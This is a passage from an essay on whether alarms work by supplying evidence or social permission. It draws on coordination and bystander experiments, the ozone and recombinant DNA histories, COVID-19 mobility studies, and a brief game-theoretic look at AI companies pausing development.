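| Shared knowledge: the messenger told both, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew | Just under half |
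| Deeper shared knowledge: the butcher also knew that the baker knew, but not that the baker knew he knew | Just under half |
| Common knowledge: a loudspeaker told everyone | About 90% |

This is the best evidence for the permission view because the test can separate evidence from permission. Bakers learned no more about the price from the loudspeaker than from the messenger, so the content of the news can't explain why nine times as many of them made buns. This result would be surprising if alarms worked only by informing people of a danger.

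The loudspeaker, though, changed the value of acting by giving bakers confidence that the butcher would do his part. It didn't spare them embarrassment, because they faced none for making the wrong buns. Applying the result to a smoky room requires assuming that people wait for their neighbours' approval in the same way as bakers wait for a butcher.

The bakers with shared knowledge also took more risks than they should have. In the simpler of the two shared conditions, the butcher was in the same position as a baker with private knowledge, since as far as he knew, nobody else had heard the price. If butchers behave like bakers, only about 10% of them would have made hot dogs. A baker could then expect 0.9 from buns on the invented payoffs, against 6 from rolls. In the deeper condition, the butcher was in the position of a baker in the simpler one, so slightly under half might have made hot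 dogs, and buns would have brought about 4. Nearly half of the bakers made buns anyway, although the lack of common knowledge gave them a good reason not to.

According to the Association for Psychological Science, Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker tested embarrassment in a separate experiment. They asked people to sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to judges on a video feed, which was actually a recording. Some singers thought the judges didn't know the singers could see them. Others thought the feed went both ways and the judges knew it. Both groups were embarrassed, but those who believed the watching was common knowledge were much more embarrassed.

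This complicates the permission view. Common knowledge of a danger may make fleeing less embarrassing, but common knowledge that someone is frightened makes fleeing more embarrassing for her. A person who slips out of a smoky room "to make a phone call" avoids making her fear common knowledge. Her colleagues may suspect the real reason, but she and they can all pretend otherwise, much as people use innuendo so they can deny what they meant. People with a good excuse to leave may therefore not need an alarm.

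### Pinker's broader claim and an independent test

Pinker's *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025) is the broadest current defence of the importance of common knowledge. It opens with the story of the emperor's new clothes. On Pinker's reading, the boy who shouted that the emperor was naked told the crowd nothing they couldn't already see, but he made sure that everyone knew that everyone knew it, and their deference turned to ridicule.

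The tale is not a pure example, because the boy's shout, like a siren, gives onlookers both information and permission. In Hans Christian Andersen's version, the swindlers claim that their cloth is invisible to anyone stupid or unfit for his office. An onlooker who sees a naked emperor may therefore wonder whether something is wrong with himself, and the shout is evidence that nothing is.

Pinker's more important claim is that people recognise common knowledge through a simple sense that something is public or "out there", which a conspicuous event can produce at once. They don't have to think through an endless chain of "I know that you know", which nobody can do. This is a reasonable answer to Grace's objection that common knowledge is too fragile for alarms to create, because people in a building don't have to be certain of each other's thoughts if a siren feels public to them.

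Pinker applies the idea of common knowledge very widely. Maier's (2025) Sunday Times review, *Steven Pinker — the problem with 'common knowledge'*, lists bank runs, joke-telling, nuclear deterrents and show trials among the things the book tries to explain. Pinker expects readers to suspect that this is too much for one idea, and he answers that common knowledge really is that powerful. A test that the idea could fail would be a better defence, and a group in Denmark ran one.

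Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, invented a game about two colleagues who arrive at work by bus ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only his own arrival time. They would like to meet in the canteen for coffee, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. Each must choose the canteen or the office without speaking to the other. Players began with a bonus. The researchers deducted a little from it when both chose the canteen, twice as much when both chose the office, and up to 921 times as much when they chose differently.

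A player who arrives at 8:50 has a colleague who came at 8:40 or will come at 9:00. A colleague who comes at 9:00 has to go to the office, and the penalty for a mismatch is so large that the 8:50 player should go there too. A player who arrives at 8:40 has a colleague who arrives at 8:30 or 8:50. Anyone who arrives at 8:50 and reasons carefully goes to the office, so the 8:40 player should do the same. The same reasoning applies to each earlier arrival time back to 8:10. Two players who arrive at 8:20 and 8:30 both have plenty of time, and each knows that the other does, but they never have common knowledge of it, so the only safe choice is the office.

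The 802 participants didn't play this way. They kept trying to meet in the canteen when they had only the shallowest shared knowledge, even after heavy penalties. Bolander and his co-authors think a few layers of shared knowledge feel the same as common knowledge. The 122 students among the players had no money at stake, but the other 680 were online workers who could lose bonuses.

In the market game about half of the bakers with shared knowledge held back, perhaps because the instructions spelled out what the butcher didn't know. Canteen players had to discover the gap themselves, and mostly didn't. Real dangers are more like the canteen, because nobody tells people who have noticed the same smoke what their neighbours don't know about each other's thoughts. If the Danish result carries over, a missing layer of knowledge will seldom stop them by itself, although their neighbours' calm faces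 might. Bolander and colleagues also note that attempts to coordinate in the market game did not rise and fall with the payoffs, although they would have if people had been calculating their profits.

Pinker's later work supports part of this criticism. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, described events to 60 people and asked what the characters believed. In one story, two neighbours watering a garden see a car crash together. When characters witnessed an event openly together, readers' average confidence that one of them knew of it was 88 out of 100. Their average confidence that he had a thought with six layers of "she knows that I know" was 73. A second study used cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee. When both guards were in the open, about 90% of the 57 viewers agreed that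 the guards could justifiably hold beliefs of any depth about each other. When neither guard could see the other, 17.5% still agreed.

People therefore distinguish public events from private ones, but they also tend to imagine common knowledge where there isn't any. Two of the researchers made this mistake themselves when they designed the second study. They assumed that one kind of private information supported a deeper belief than it does, and the third researcher caught the error.

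The paper also concedes that, although the earlier games show that public news leads people to coordinate, they don't prove that people do so by thinking about what others think. Coral times the release of its eggs and sperm by the full moon without thinking. A siren might similarly prompt people to move together without any of them wondering what the others would think, in which case it wouldn't need to give permission.

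### When one volunteer is enough

The baker needs the butcher's cooperation, but in many emergencies one person's action is enough for everyone. Each bystander wants somebody to help but would prefer it to be somebody else. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this situation the Volunteer's Dilemma.

Thomas, De Freitas and colleagues (2016), in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect*, turned the dilemma into another market game. Jarrett (2016), in *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility*, describes the rules. More than 2,000 online volunteers, in groups of two or five, played for real money as merchants renting imaginary stalls that earned them $1 a day. Sometimes the manager needed one merchant to fetch supplies, and the merchant who did so gave up half of that day's earnings. If nobody went, the manager fined everyone $1.

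A merchant who knows that nobody else has heard should help, because she keeps 50 cents instead of nothing. If she instead knows that another merchant has heard and thinks he is the only one, she can expect him to help, so she can stay at her stall. Each further layer of knowledge reverses whether she should help. An excerpt from Pinker's book in Behavioral Scientist describes what the participants did.

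| What the participant knew | What a shrewd player expects of the other merchant | What participants tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| That help was needed | He hasn't heard, so he won't help | Help |
| Also that the other merchant knew | He thinks he is the only one, so he will help | Hold back |
| Also that he knew that the participant knew | He is counting on the participant | Help |
| One layer more | He expects the participant to hold back, so he will help | Hold back |
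| Everything, from a loudspeaker | He might do either | Somewhere in between |

When the news came by loudspeaker, merchants in groups of five were less likely to help than merchants in pairs, the classic bystander effect of the 1968 experiments. Group size made little or no difference when merchants had private knowledge or a level of knowledge between private and common.

A short calculation shows why public news has this effect. Suppose that everyone has heard the loudspeaker and each merchant helps with probability h. A merchant who helps keeps 50 cents. One who doesn't keeps her dollar unless all of the others hold back too, which in a group of n has probability (1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹. The two choices are equally good when

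1 − (1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.5.

With two merchants, each one's chance of helping, h, is 50%, and the chance that at least one helps is 75%. With five, h is about 16%, and the chance that at least one helps falls to 58%. If the manager had told only one merchant, that merchant would have had every reason to go.

This is evidence against the idea that common knowledge frees a passive group to act. A public announcement that the manager needs help gives each merchant a reason to think somebody else will provide it. Raising a fire alarm or reporting a flaw in a bridge has the same structure, since only one person needs to act.

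However, people helped more after a public announcement than when each had found out in secret that the other had heard. Two merchants with this one-sided knowledge would each expect the other to help, so neither would, and a loudspeaker would improve matters. The game also leaves out the fear of ridicule, which can keep a group passive. Helping cost the merchants money but could not make them look foolish. The experiment shows that common knowledge changes both what people expect others to do and what they expect others to think of them, and that these changes can have opposite effects on helping.

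Jarrett reports that the researchers admit the game lacks realism but suggest practical uses if the results hold outside it. Someone emailing a request for help can use "cc" or "bcc" to control who knows that others have received it. By the same reasoning, a warning that requires one person to act may work better if it goes only to that person. Grace's proposal to appoint something like a fire warden avoids the problem differently, because everybody knows whose job it is.

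### When common knowledge is needed

The two market games differ in how the value of one person's action depends on what others do. In the rule for when a person reacts, L, the loss she avoids, can vary with n, which now stands for the number of other people who react:

p × L(n) > c + s × (1 − q).

For the baker, who needs the butcher, L(0) is zero and L(1) is large. For the merchant, L(0) is large and L(1) is zero, because in that case the supplies are already on their way. Someone leaving a burning building differs from both because she escapes the fire whether or not anyone comes with her.

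The woman in the smoky meeting room illustrates this last case. She puts the chance of a dangerous fire at 2%, which makes her expected loss from staying 20. Leaving costs her 5, plus an expected penalty of 30 if her colleagues stay and disapprove. To see the effect of their company alone, suppose that she pays no penalty if they leave too, and that her estimate of the danger doesn't change. Her expected losses are then:

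| | Her colleagues leave too | Her colleagues stay |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves | 5 | 35 |
| She stays | 20 | 20 |

Without the penalty, she would lose only 5 by leaving, whatever the others did, so she should leave. The penalty makes her choice resemble the baker's. She should now leave only if she thinks the others are more likely than not to leave too, and a public signal could persuade her of that.

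But the resemblance is superficial, because she can leave without the others if the fire seems likely enough. Once she puts the chance above 3.5%, her expected loss from staying exceeds 35 and she goes alone. A baker who is sure that the butcher won't make hot dogs earns nothing from buns, however high their price. The woman's penalty for leaving can also shrink gradually. If a colleague gets up with her, the penalty only has to fall from 30 to below 15 for her to leave. She may also leave if two others separately tell her that the smoke worries them, because she can then expect some approval. Neither of the two knows about the other, so the group doesn't even have shared knowledge of its worry.

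Common knowledge is therefore most important when a person gains little by acting unless others act too. If she can save herself alone, only the social penalty deters her, and better evidence, shared knowledge or one ally may be enough to overcome it. The permission view fits this case only when the penalty is large compared with the danger people perceive. If one volunteer can save everybody, common knowledge may even make each person less likely to act.

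Advertising provides a rough test of this condition outside the laboratory. Pinker describes research by the political scientist Michael Chwe on the Super Bowl, the American football final, whose viewers know that a great many others are watching. Chwe found that companies advertise there more heavily for things people consume in public, such as cars, beer and shoes, than for batteries, motor oil and breakfast cereal. Unlike a battery, a new kind of computer is a poor purchase unless enough other people buy it to attract software, and Apple introduced the Macintosh with a Super Bowl advertisement in 1984. Chwe tried to separate the effect of common knowledge from that of a huge audience, and found that sellers of publicly consumed goods also paid more per viewer. These findings are correlations, and companies that sell such goods may differ from the others in other ways.

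### Leaving, speaking up and stopping

A person can save herself by leaving a building, so the permission view applies only if embarrassment is holding her back. An alarm may help her overcome it, but so may a stronger smell of smoke, a friend at the next desk or a decent excuse. Calling the fire brigade from the same room is closer to the merchants' problem, and everyone who hears the alarm can assume that somebody else has already called.

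Speaking up about a risk is harder to classify because it can serve two purposes. If the authorities would act on a single credible warning, the merchants' calculation applies to the whole field. Suppose 100 experts all know that the others see the danger, and speaking harms each of them half as much as a warning would benefit her. Each then speaks with a probability of about 0.7%, and the chance that anyone does is about 50%. Private responsibility or less personal harm from speaking would change this, but telling them all again that they agree would not.

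If the authorities will listen only when many experts speak, each expert needs the others, as the baker needs the butcher. But the experts don't have to speak at the same moment. One can go first, bear the embarrassment and make it easier for the next, as in Grace's account of gradual escalation. This works as long as going first is unpleasant but not ruinous. It is ruinous in an example that Pacific Standard quotes from the 2014 study: "If one protester shows up he gets shot", while a million might drive out the dictator. Protesters then have a strong reason to wait until they know that others will come.

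Common knowledge seems most necessary for halting a costly project when rivals may continue theirs. A company that stops alone gives up its profit and may barely reduce the danger. The joint slowdown that leaders of some AI companies called for in 2026 has this problem. Suppose each company's payoffs are like the baker's, with 9 if all stop, 6 if all continue and 0 for a company that stops alone. A company should then stop only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that all the others will. Even an announcement as effective as the loudspeaker might not be enough. If there are five companies and each is 90% likely to join, independently of the rest, the chance that the other four all join is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below two thirds.

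Those figures leave out what a company would earn by continuing while its rivals stop. If that is less than 9, each company wants to stop if the others do, but they lack common knowledge that they all will. If it is 11, each company does better by continuing whatever the others do, because it earns 11 instead of 9 if they stop and 6 instead of 0 if they continue. This is a Prisoners' Dilemma, which Pinker separates from the coordination problems that common knowledge can solve. The companies might all approve of stopping, know that they all approve, and still continue. They would need a way to check on each other and punish cheating.

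Evidence can move the companies from one position to the other. If they came to believe that even a lone developer would probably cause a disaster that harmed it too, the payoff for continuing alone might fall from 11 to below 9. Each company would then prefer to stop with the others, if it was confident that they had seen the evidence and drawn the same conclusion. So an alarm for such a project would first have to persuade the companies that the danger was real, and a public signal would be useful only after that.

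## Ozone, recombinant DNA and COVID-19

Grace supports her gradual-escalation view by listing public risks that people have treated with plenty of caution, though she knows of no fire alarm for them. Her examples include climate change, the ozone layer, recombinant DNA and COVID-19.

She admits that her list is sketchy. On climate change, she notes that people have called Californian wildfires and Greta Thunberg's speeches "fire alarms", but no such event has made everyone agree. The bombing of Hiroshima comes closest to a moment when the whole world could take a danger seriously together, but Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. She adds that surrendering may not be much like leaving a burning building. The histories of ozone and recombinant DNA are detailed enough to test her account, and COVID-19 is the hardest case for it.

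### How concern spreads without an alarm

Grace suggests that once somebody has risked embarrassment by acting and a second person has joined in, a small group can form whose members care more about each other's approval than about mockery from outside. She points to Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, in which actors gave wrong answers to an easy question in front of a real subject. When one actor gave the right answer, the subject gave it too and was friendly towards that actor. Later joiners have two groups to choose between, so even a conformist can join the worried one.

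The rule for when a person reacts, p × L > c + s × (1 − q), shows how this could work without new evidence. Suppose there are eleven people in the smoky meeting room, with L still at 1,000, c at 5 and s at 40, and q is the share of the other ten who have already left. The first to leave must think the chance of a dangerous fire is above 4.5%. That threshold falls to 4.1% for the second person, 3.7% for the third, and so on down to 0.5% for the last. If their estimates run in even steps from 4.6% down to 0.6%, all eleven leave one after another without an alarm. But if the most worried person's estimate is 4.4% instead, nobody leaves.

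In reality each departure would also be some evidence of fire, which makes the chain harder to break, but it can still fail at the start. An alarm that made everybody sure of approval would free all eleven to leave, whether or not any of them was unusually worried. This is the best reason to want an alarm even if escalation often works.

People can also make each other less concerned. Grace was once standing in a foreign square with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. People glanced round, joked about bombs and changed the subject. She stayed worried and quietly looked for news on her phone. She suspects that the more concerned people became less so when their jokes met only other jokes. If she is right, the group became calmer without learning anything about the bang. Sharing impressions can make a group more accurate only if someone investigates.

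She also notices that many people voice fears loudly on very little evidence, which fits badly with the idea that fear is shameful. Her explanation is that concerns come to signal which political side a person is on. Someone whose side shares a fear has no reason to play it down, and may be embarrassed to show too little of it.

### Ozone

Ozone in the upper atmosphere, or stratosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because the chemicals were stable and harmless to breathe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that, because CFCs were so stable, they would drift up intact until ultraviolet light broke them apart, and that the chlorine they released would destroy ozone.

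| Step | New evidence | What became public | Who had already acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974: the hypothesis | A chemical calculation, with no measured loss of ozone | A paper in *Nature* in June, then press coverage from September | Nobody outside the laboratory |
| 1976: the National Academy of Sciences report | Measurements had found CFCs in the stratosphere, as the hypothesis predicted | The Academy's judgement that the hypothesis was sound | Campaigners had petitioned for a ban, Oregon had passed one, and the company Johnson Wax had given up CFCs |
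| 1977–78: the aerosol bans | Little since the report | American rules against most CFC spray cans, and a Swedish ban | Shoppers had been buying fewer spray cans |
| 1985: the Antarctic finding | Springtime ozone over a British station had fallen by more than a third | A second *Nature* paper in May, then satellite maps of the "hole" | Some 20 countries had signed a general treaty on ozone in March |
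| 1987: the Montreal Protocol | Growing signs that chlorine caused the hole, but no proof until after the signing | A treaty to halve CFC consumption in stages | The United States and a few others had been pressing for limits for years |

Grace considers the 1976 report the closest thing to a fire alarm in this history, but thinks that people who were already concerned must have prompted it. She compares them to someone who smells smoke, goes looking, finds a fire and comes back to tell friends. The history supports her, because by the time the Academy reported, a state legislature, a manufacturer and many shoppers had already acted on the basis of a calculation.

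The report was also an unusual alarm, because its committee thought regulation would almost certainly become necessary but advised waiting up to two years for better science. American regulators announced their plans the next month anyway. They seem to have used the report as citable evidence for what many of them already wanted to do, which fits Grace's idea that an impersonal authority helps people who are already worried.

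Embarrassment explains little about the order of events. Spray cans went first because pumps and roll-on deodorants were cheap substitutes that nobody needed permission to buy. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no cheap substitute, and governments left them alone for another decade. In the rule, c was small for spray cans and large for refrigerators and air conditioners.

The evidence also weakened for a while. The Academy's estimate of how much ozone CFCs would eventually destroy fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984, and pressure for further limits eased. That response was sensible given the estimates, but it turned out to be wrong. The British team's Antarctic measurements showed a far larger loss than any model had predicted, which greatly raised p for anyone who had trusted the models. The finding also produced a picture that everyone could see and discuss, so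 we can't tell from the history how much of its effect came from evidence and how much from common knowledge.

The Montreal Protocol needed more than evidence or permission. Governments also had to act together, because a country that gave up CFCs alone would lose its market to foreign producers and barely protect the ozone layer. Still, they signed before an expedition published its proof that chlorine was destroying the Antarctic ozone. An earlier promise by DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, may have mattered too. In 1975 it publicly promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a danger to health, but DuPont itself would judge when that condition was met. It announced its withdrawal thirteen years later, in March 1988, after an international panel had found ozone losses outside the Antarctic as well.

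### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some of them wanted to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The fear was that an altered strain carrying tumour virus genes or antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory.

| Step | New evidence | What became public | Who had already acted |
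|---|---|---|---|
| 1973: the first letter | At a June conference Herbert Boyer described a simple way to join DNA and copy it in bacteria | A letter in *Science* asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards | Paul Berg had put off an experiment with a monkey tumour virus in 1971 |
| 1974: the second letter | Researchers had copied frog genes in bacteria | A request by eleven scientists that colleagues hold off from two kinds of experiment | Some of the eleven, who had such experiments in hand or within reach |
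| 1975: the Asilomar conference | No sign of harm, and some data on how poorly laboratory strains survive in the gut | A statement that most work could resume under safeguards matched to its risk | Laboratories had kept to the voluntary halt since July |
| 1976: the guidelines | Little | Rules from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), binding on research it funded | Scientists were already working under the Asilomar statement |

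The early stages of the recombinant DNA case look almost exactly like the conversations about smoke that Grace describes. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack heard about Berg's plan and phoned him to ask whether he had considered the danger. Berg was annoyed at first, but he consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment. Two years later the conference audience voted by a large majority to write to the Academy, but only narrowly to publish the letter. Many of them were apparently willing to admit their worry to an official body but reluctant to admit it publicly. Grace mentions that other scientists opposed the cautious scientists until the end. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, argued at Asilomar for dropping the halt.

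No step in the table brought evidence that the experiments had hurt anyone. The new evidence showed that they were becoming easier to do, which brought any danger there might be closer. The evidence view can explain growing concern this way. It less easily explains the halt of July 1974, when researchers around the world stopped work they had been free to do the day before, although they had known about the techniques for months.

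The second letter had most of the features of the alarm that Grace suggests building for AI. It named the experiments and who should refrain from them, and it came from people whom the field respected. Biologists who had wanted to wait could now do so without looking timid and with less fear that a rival would publish first, while those who had not wanted to wait would have to explain themselves. This supports the permission view better than anything in the history of ozone does, although a warning from Berg and Watson was also evidence, since they knew the work better than most readers did.

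So the case supports both sides of the dispute. There was no natural alarm, as Grace maintains, and worried people raised one another's concern in private for three years. But the field stopped only after they created an alarm and sounded it.

It is harder to say whether the halt was a good decision. The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within three years. That might mean the precautions worked, but most biologists concluded that the danger had been much smaller than they had feared. Escalating concern can lead to action even when the concern is inaccurate.

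### Why dxu was not persuaded

dxu is the pseudonym of the LessWrong commenter who asked how COVID-19, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and Chernobyl could have happened if gradual escalation works. The commenter also cites the failure to stop global warming. Societies coordinate after a disaster, dxu argues, but there is remarkably little evidence that they coordinate well before one unless somebody has built a way of creating common knowledge.

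The two accidents of 1986 fit this argument less well than they seem to. On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA managers in a conference call not to launch in such cold. Everybody on the call knew of the objection and knew that the others did. Thiokol's managers then withdrew it under pressure, and the officials with the final say did not hear about it. The engineers lacked authority and a way to reach those officials, but they had already spoken up, so they did not lack permission to worry.

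The operators at Chernobyl lacked information. The reactor's control rods could briefly increase its power when they entered the core, and the designers knew this but had not made it clear to the operators. Some technicians on duty did have doubts about the test. *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?*, a forum essay, imagines them removing the engineer in charge. It argues that they would not have received a medal, because powerful people wanted the test completed and would have been hard to convince that a disaster had been averted. In the rule, their s was enormous, but it was a punishment for disobedience. A siren might have helped them only if someone with more power than their boss had committed to obeying it.

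Both accidents show that escalation can fail inside an organisation where a few people can silence the first person to worry, but they are weaker evidence about a society where that person can go to a newspaper.

### The alarm of 30 January 2020

COVID-19 is a better test, because the world did have an official alarm. Under international health law, the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which reaches every government. The WHO's emergency committee first met on 22 January 2020 but did not recommend a declaration, according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). The WHO made the declaration eight days later, on 30 January.

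Very little followed the declaration. The summary of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), an international review of what went wrong, states that too many countries chose to "wait and see" for the next month. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel calling February 2020 "a lost month" and asking why the declaration did not spur more action. But the panel also pointed to several countries that acted straight after the declaration and had few deaths, according to Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021).

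If governments had privately wanted to act but feared looking hysterical, the declaration should have freed many of them to act. It was public, it came from the recognised authority, and each government knew the others had received it. The lost month is therefore awkward for the permission view.

The panel's own explanation was that governments failed to grasp that the declaration was the loudest alarm the WHO's director-general could sound (Medical Xpress, 2021). Building occupants had the same trouble with the standard evacuation signal. The WHO had also declared five such emergencies since 2009, and most countries had not needed drastic measures at home for any of them. A health minister who remembered this would have reason to treat the sixth as weak evidence of danger to her own country, much as the airport porters treated their alarm.

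That week's evidence may not have impressed her either. On 30 January the WHO knew of fewer than a hundred cases outside China and no deaths there. The panel thought the threat should still have been clear, but it was writing a year later. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* describes many countries as seeming to hope that the outbreak would not hit them. That could be rational doubt or wishful thinking, and we can't tell which from the record of what governments did.

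Aditi Tandon, reporting on the panel's findings, writes that governments took serious action only once the number of cases had risen dramatically. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired the panel, was harsher. Jason Gale quotes her saying that some countries did more only when intensive-care beds started to fill, "and by then it was too late". This is how people behave if they are waiting for evidence, and for more of it than was safe.

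On 11 March the WHO's director-general used a different word for the outbreak, calling it a pandemic (WHO, 2020). He reported more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries and 4,291 deaths, and said that cases outside China had grown thirteenfold in two weeks. He added that the word did not change the organisation's assessment of the threat or what countries should do. According to the UK COVID-19 inquiry's copy of the WHO text, he also said, "We have rung the alarm bell loud and clear."

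The word "pandemic" had no standing in health law, but the public knew it, unlike the phrase used in January. According to the World Economic Forum's *Coronavirus is officially a pandemic* (2020), the WHO had avoided the word for weeks for fear of causing panic. That worry makes sense only if an alarm can move people beyond what the facts would justify.

Behaviour in rich countries changed within days of the WHO calling the outbreak a pandemic. If people were responding to a new label for an unchanged assessment, they were responding to something other than evidence. But few listeners would have separated the label from the assessment. Someone who hears that the WHO has finally called an outbreak a pandemic will suppose that things have got worse, and in the previous two weeks they had. The word was also not the only possible cause of the change. Italy had locked down its whole territory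 two days earlier, and the United States declared a national emergency two days later. *The safest time to fly* describes the American declaration as the first important signal to the whole nation that the threat was real, although the country had confirmed its first case on 21 January.

### What emptied the shops

*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) uses phone-location records to study why Americans started to stay away from other people. It follows visits to 2.25 million businesses from the start of March to the middle of May. Visits fell by about 60%, and the fall began before most places had ordered anybody to stay at home.

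Goolsbee and Syverson then estimated how much of the fall the orders had caused. They compared businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, for example, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa did not. Businesses on both sides of such borders lost most of their customers, and those under an order lost only slightly more. Legal restrictions explained about 7 of the 60 percentage points. Simply comparing weeks with and without an order would have overstated the effect, attributing a drop of more than half to the orders, because the virus was frightening people and pushing officials to act at the same time.

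They attribute most of the rest to fear of infection. Visits fell further where more local people had died, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade. Permission can't easily explain that move, because neighbours would hardly think a shopper timid for choosing the quieter grocery. When places lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%, roughly as much as they had fallen when the orders began.

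The method can't show that evidence drove everything except those 7 points, because comparing neighbouring towns in the same week removes whatever affected both of them. That includes the WHO's announcement, the national emergency, the news from Italy and the sight of everybody else staying in. Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that local deaths, taken at face value, would account for a fall of around 30 points, which leaves some 23 points that neither orders nor local deaths explain. National signals could have served as evidence, permission or both. The estimate for orders may also be low if people in Davenport took the order across the river as a warning.

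Other researchers credit governments with far more. Wellenius, Vispute and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of social distancing policies on mobility and COVID-19 case growth*, measured the time that Google users spent away from home in the week before and the week after each state acted. Time away fell by 9.9% after a declaration of emergency, by a further 24.5% after the first distancing measures, such as closing schools or bars, and by a further 29.0% after an order to shelter in place. Applied one after another, these reductions come to

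1 − (0.901 × 0.755 × 0.710) ≈ 52%.

That is close to what Goolsbee and Syverson got from their simple comparison, before they accounted for anything else happening at the time. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from method. In one week of March, 48 states adopted their first distancing measure, and a before-and-after comparison counts nearly everything else that changed in those days as an effect of the measure. Wellenius and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that some counties had acted before their states.

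Their smallest figure, for declarations of emergency, is the most useful here because a declaration did not necessarily tell anyone to stay at home. It therefore comes closer than an order does to an alarm without a command. In the week after a declaration, time away from home fell by about a tenth. Visits to grocery shops and pharmacies rose by 8.2%, presumably because people were stocking up, as one would expect if they had learned that trouble was coming. Wellenius and colleagues suggest that official messages, news coverage or the example of other countries had influenced people.

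Two more studies of phone data show that many Americans began staying home before they were ordered to. Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Human mobility trends during the early stage of the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that the share of Americans staying at home rose from 20% to 35%, with a quick change around the national declaration of 13 March. The share rose by an average of 4.3 points from the week before a state's order to the week after. In Washington, D.C., it doubled from 27% to 54% in two weeks before any order, according to *Mobile device location data reveal human mobility response to state-level stay-at-home orders*. Lee and colleagues point out that cases were rising fast on the same dates, so they can't separate the effect of the declaration from that of the outbreak.

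For shopping streets, however, *Covid-19 restriction policies and shopping streets* reports that each of two lockdowns cut the number of visitors by 45% to 50% in the short run, while advice to keep a distance made a negligible difference. A lockdown closes the shops, which approval and information cannot do. Employers may also need an order before they send staff home, and a worker whose boss expects her at her desk literally needs permission to stay away.

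People's beliefs about the figures also mattered. The economists Yang, Gaulin and colleagues (2025) find in *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* that residents of some states cut their movements much more than others for the same number of reported cases. The response was weaker where President Trump was more popular, which they interpret as a sign that people there found the threat less credible. In their model, if the whole country had responded to case reports as weakly as West Virginia did, more than 240,000 additional people would have died before June 2020. If it had responded as Massachusetts did, about 24,000 fewer people would have died.

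Yang and colleagues read this as evidence about information, and people are indeed unlikely to act on a warning they disbelieve. But the result fits Grace's remarks on political sides equally well, because a precaution that one side's supporters admire may embarrass the other's. In 2021 she found it awkward to wear a heavy-duty respirator among people without one, and a friend found it about as awkward to go without a mask among people wearing them. The phone records can't distinguish people who think the virus is harmless from people who fear what their friends would say.

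The mobility research supports Grace's point that ordinary people did not need a legal order or a siren before they changed how they lived. But it also supports dxu, because they changed in the middle of March, well after the official alarm at the end of January.

### Risks that nobody remembers

Grace's examples share a weakness as evidence for her view. Ozone and recombinant DNA come to mind because the people who worried about them prevailed, leaving behind a treaty and a famous conference. If societies responded in time to only five of every twenty real dangers, someone looking for examples would still tend to find those five.

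In contrast, early alarm about leaded petrol did not lead to prompt national action. Several workers at a New Jersey refinery died in 1924 after making the lead additive. Newspapers covered the deaths, some places banned the fuel, and public-health specialists warned that exhaust would slowly poison city dwellers. In 1926 a federal committee concluded that there were no good grounds for prohibiting it. The United States did not begin to phase it out until the 1970s, even though the case had the early worriers, public argument and growing number of concerned people that escalation requires.

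Grace could reply that she only wants to show that concern often spreads without an alarm, and a handful of cases is enough for that. The cases don't show that concern usually spreads, or that it spreads in proportion to the danger. To learn that, one would have to take a set of early warnings, true and false, and count how many led to action and after how long.

### Acting in time

The length of a delay matters because dangers grow at different speeds. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, which was slow even for ozone, and the Antarctic hole opened in the meantime. CFCs last for decades in the air, so scientists don't expect the hole to close until about the 2060s. But the damage built up gradually enough for a late treaty to prevent most of it. The halt on recombinant DNA experiments came before any harm, and the danger proved small, so we can't learn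 from that case how much harm a delay would have done.

Delay does much more harm in an epidemic. Taken at face value, the thirteenfold growth that the WHO reported on 11 March means that known cases outside China were doubling every 3.8 days and growing about 3.6-fold each week, though wider testing accounts for some of that growth. *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* cites an estimate that imposing American lockdowns one day earlier would have cut the death rate by 2.4%. If each further day had the same proportional effect, which is a guess, locking down two weeks earlier would have cut it by 29%.

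The Americans who stopped shopping in the middle of March may each have judged the evidence in front of them reasonably. They responded to deaths nearby, but a death reflects an infection from weeks before, and by then the virus had spread to many more people. When a danger doubles in days, a response that tracks visible harm will always be late, even if nobody is embarrassed and everyone judges the harm correctly. To act in time, people had to respond to reports from Wuhan in January, when there was still almost no local evidence.

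## The 2023 public statements on AI risk

Biologists halted their recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 because respected colleagues had asked them to in a published letter. AI researchers made similar public appeals in spring 2023, when the public had no harm to look at and no measurement comparable to the Antarctic ozone figures. Any effect these appeals had came from who signed them and how many people joined in, so they are a good place to look for alarms that work by giving permission.

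### Two letters and a resignation

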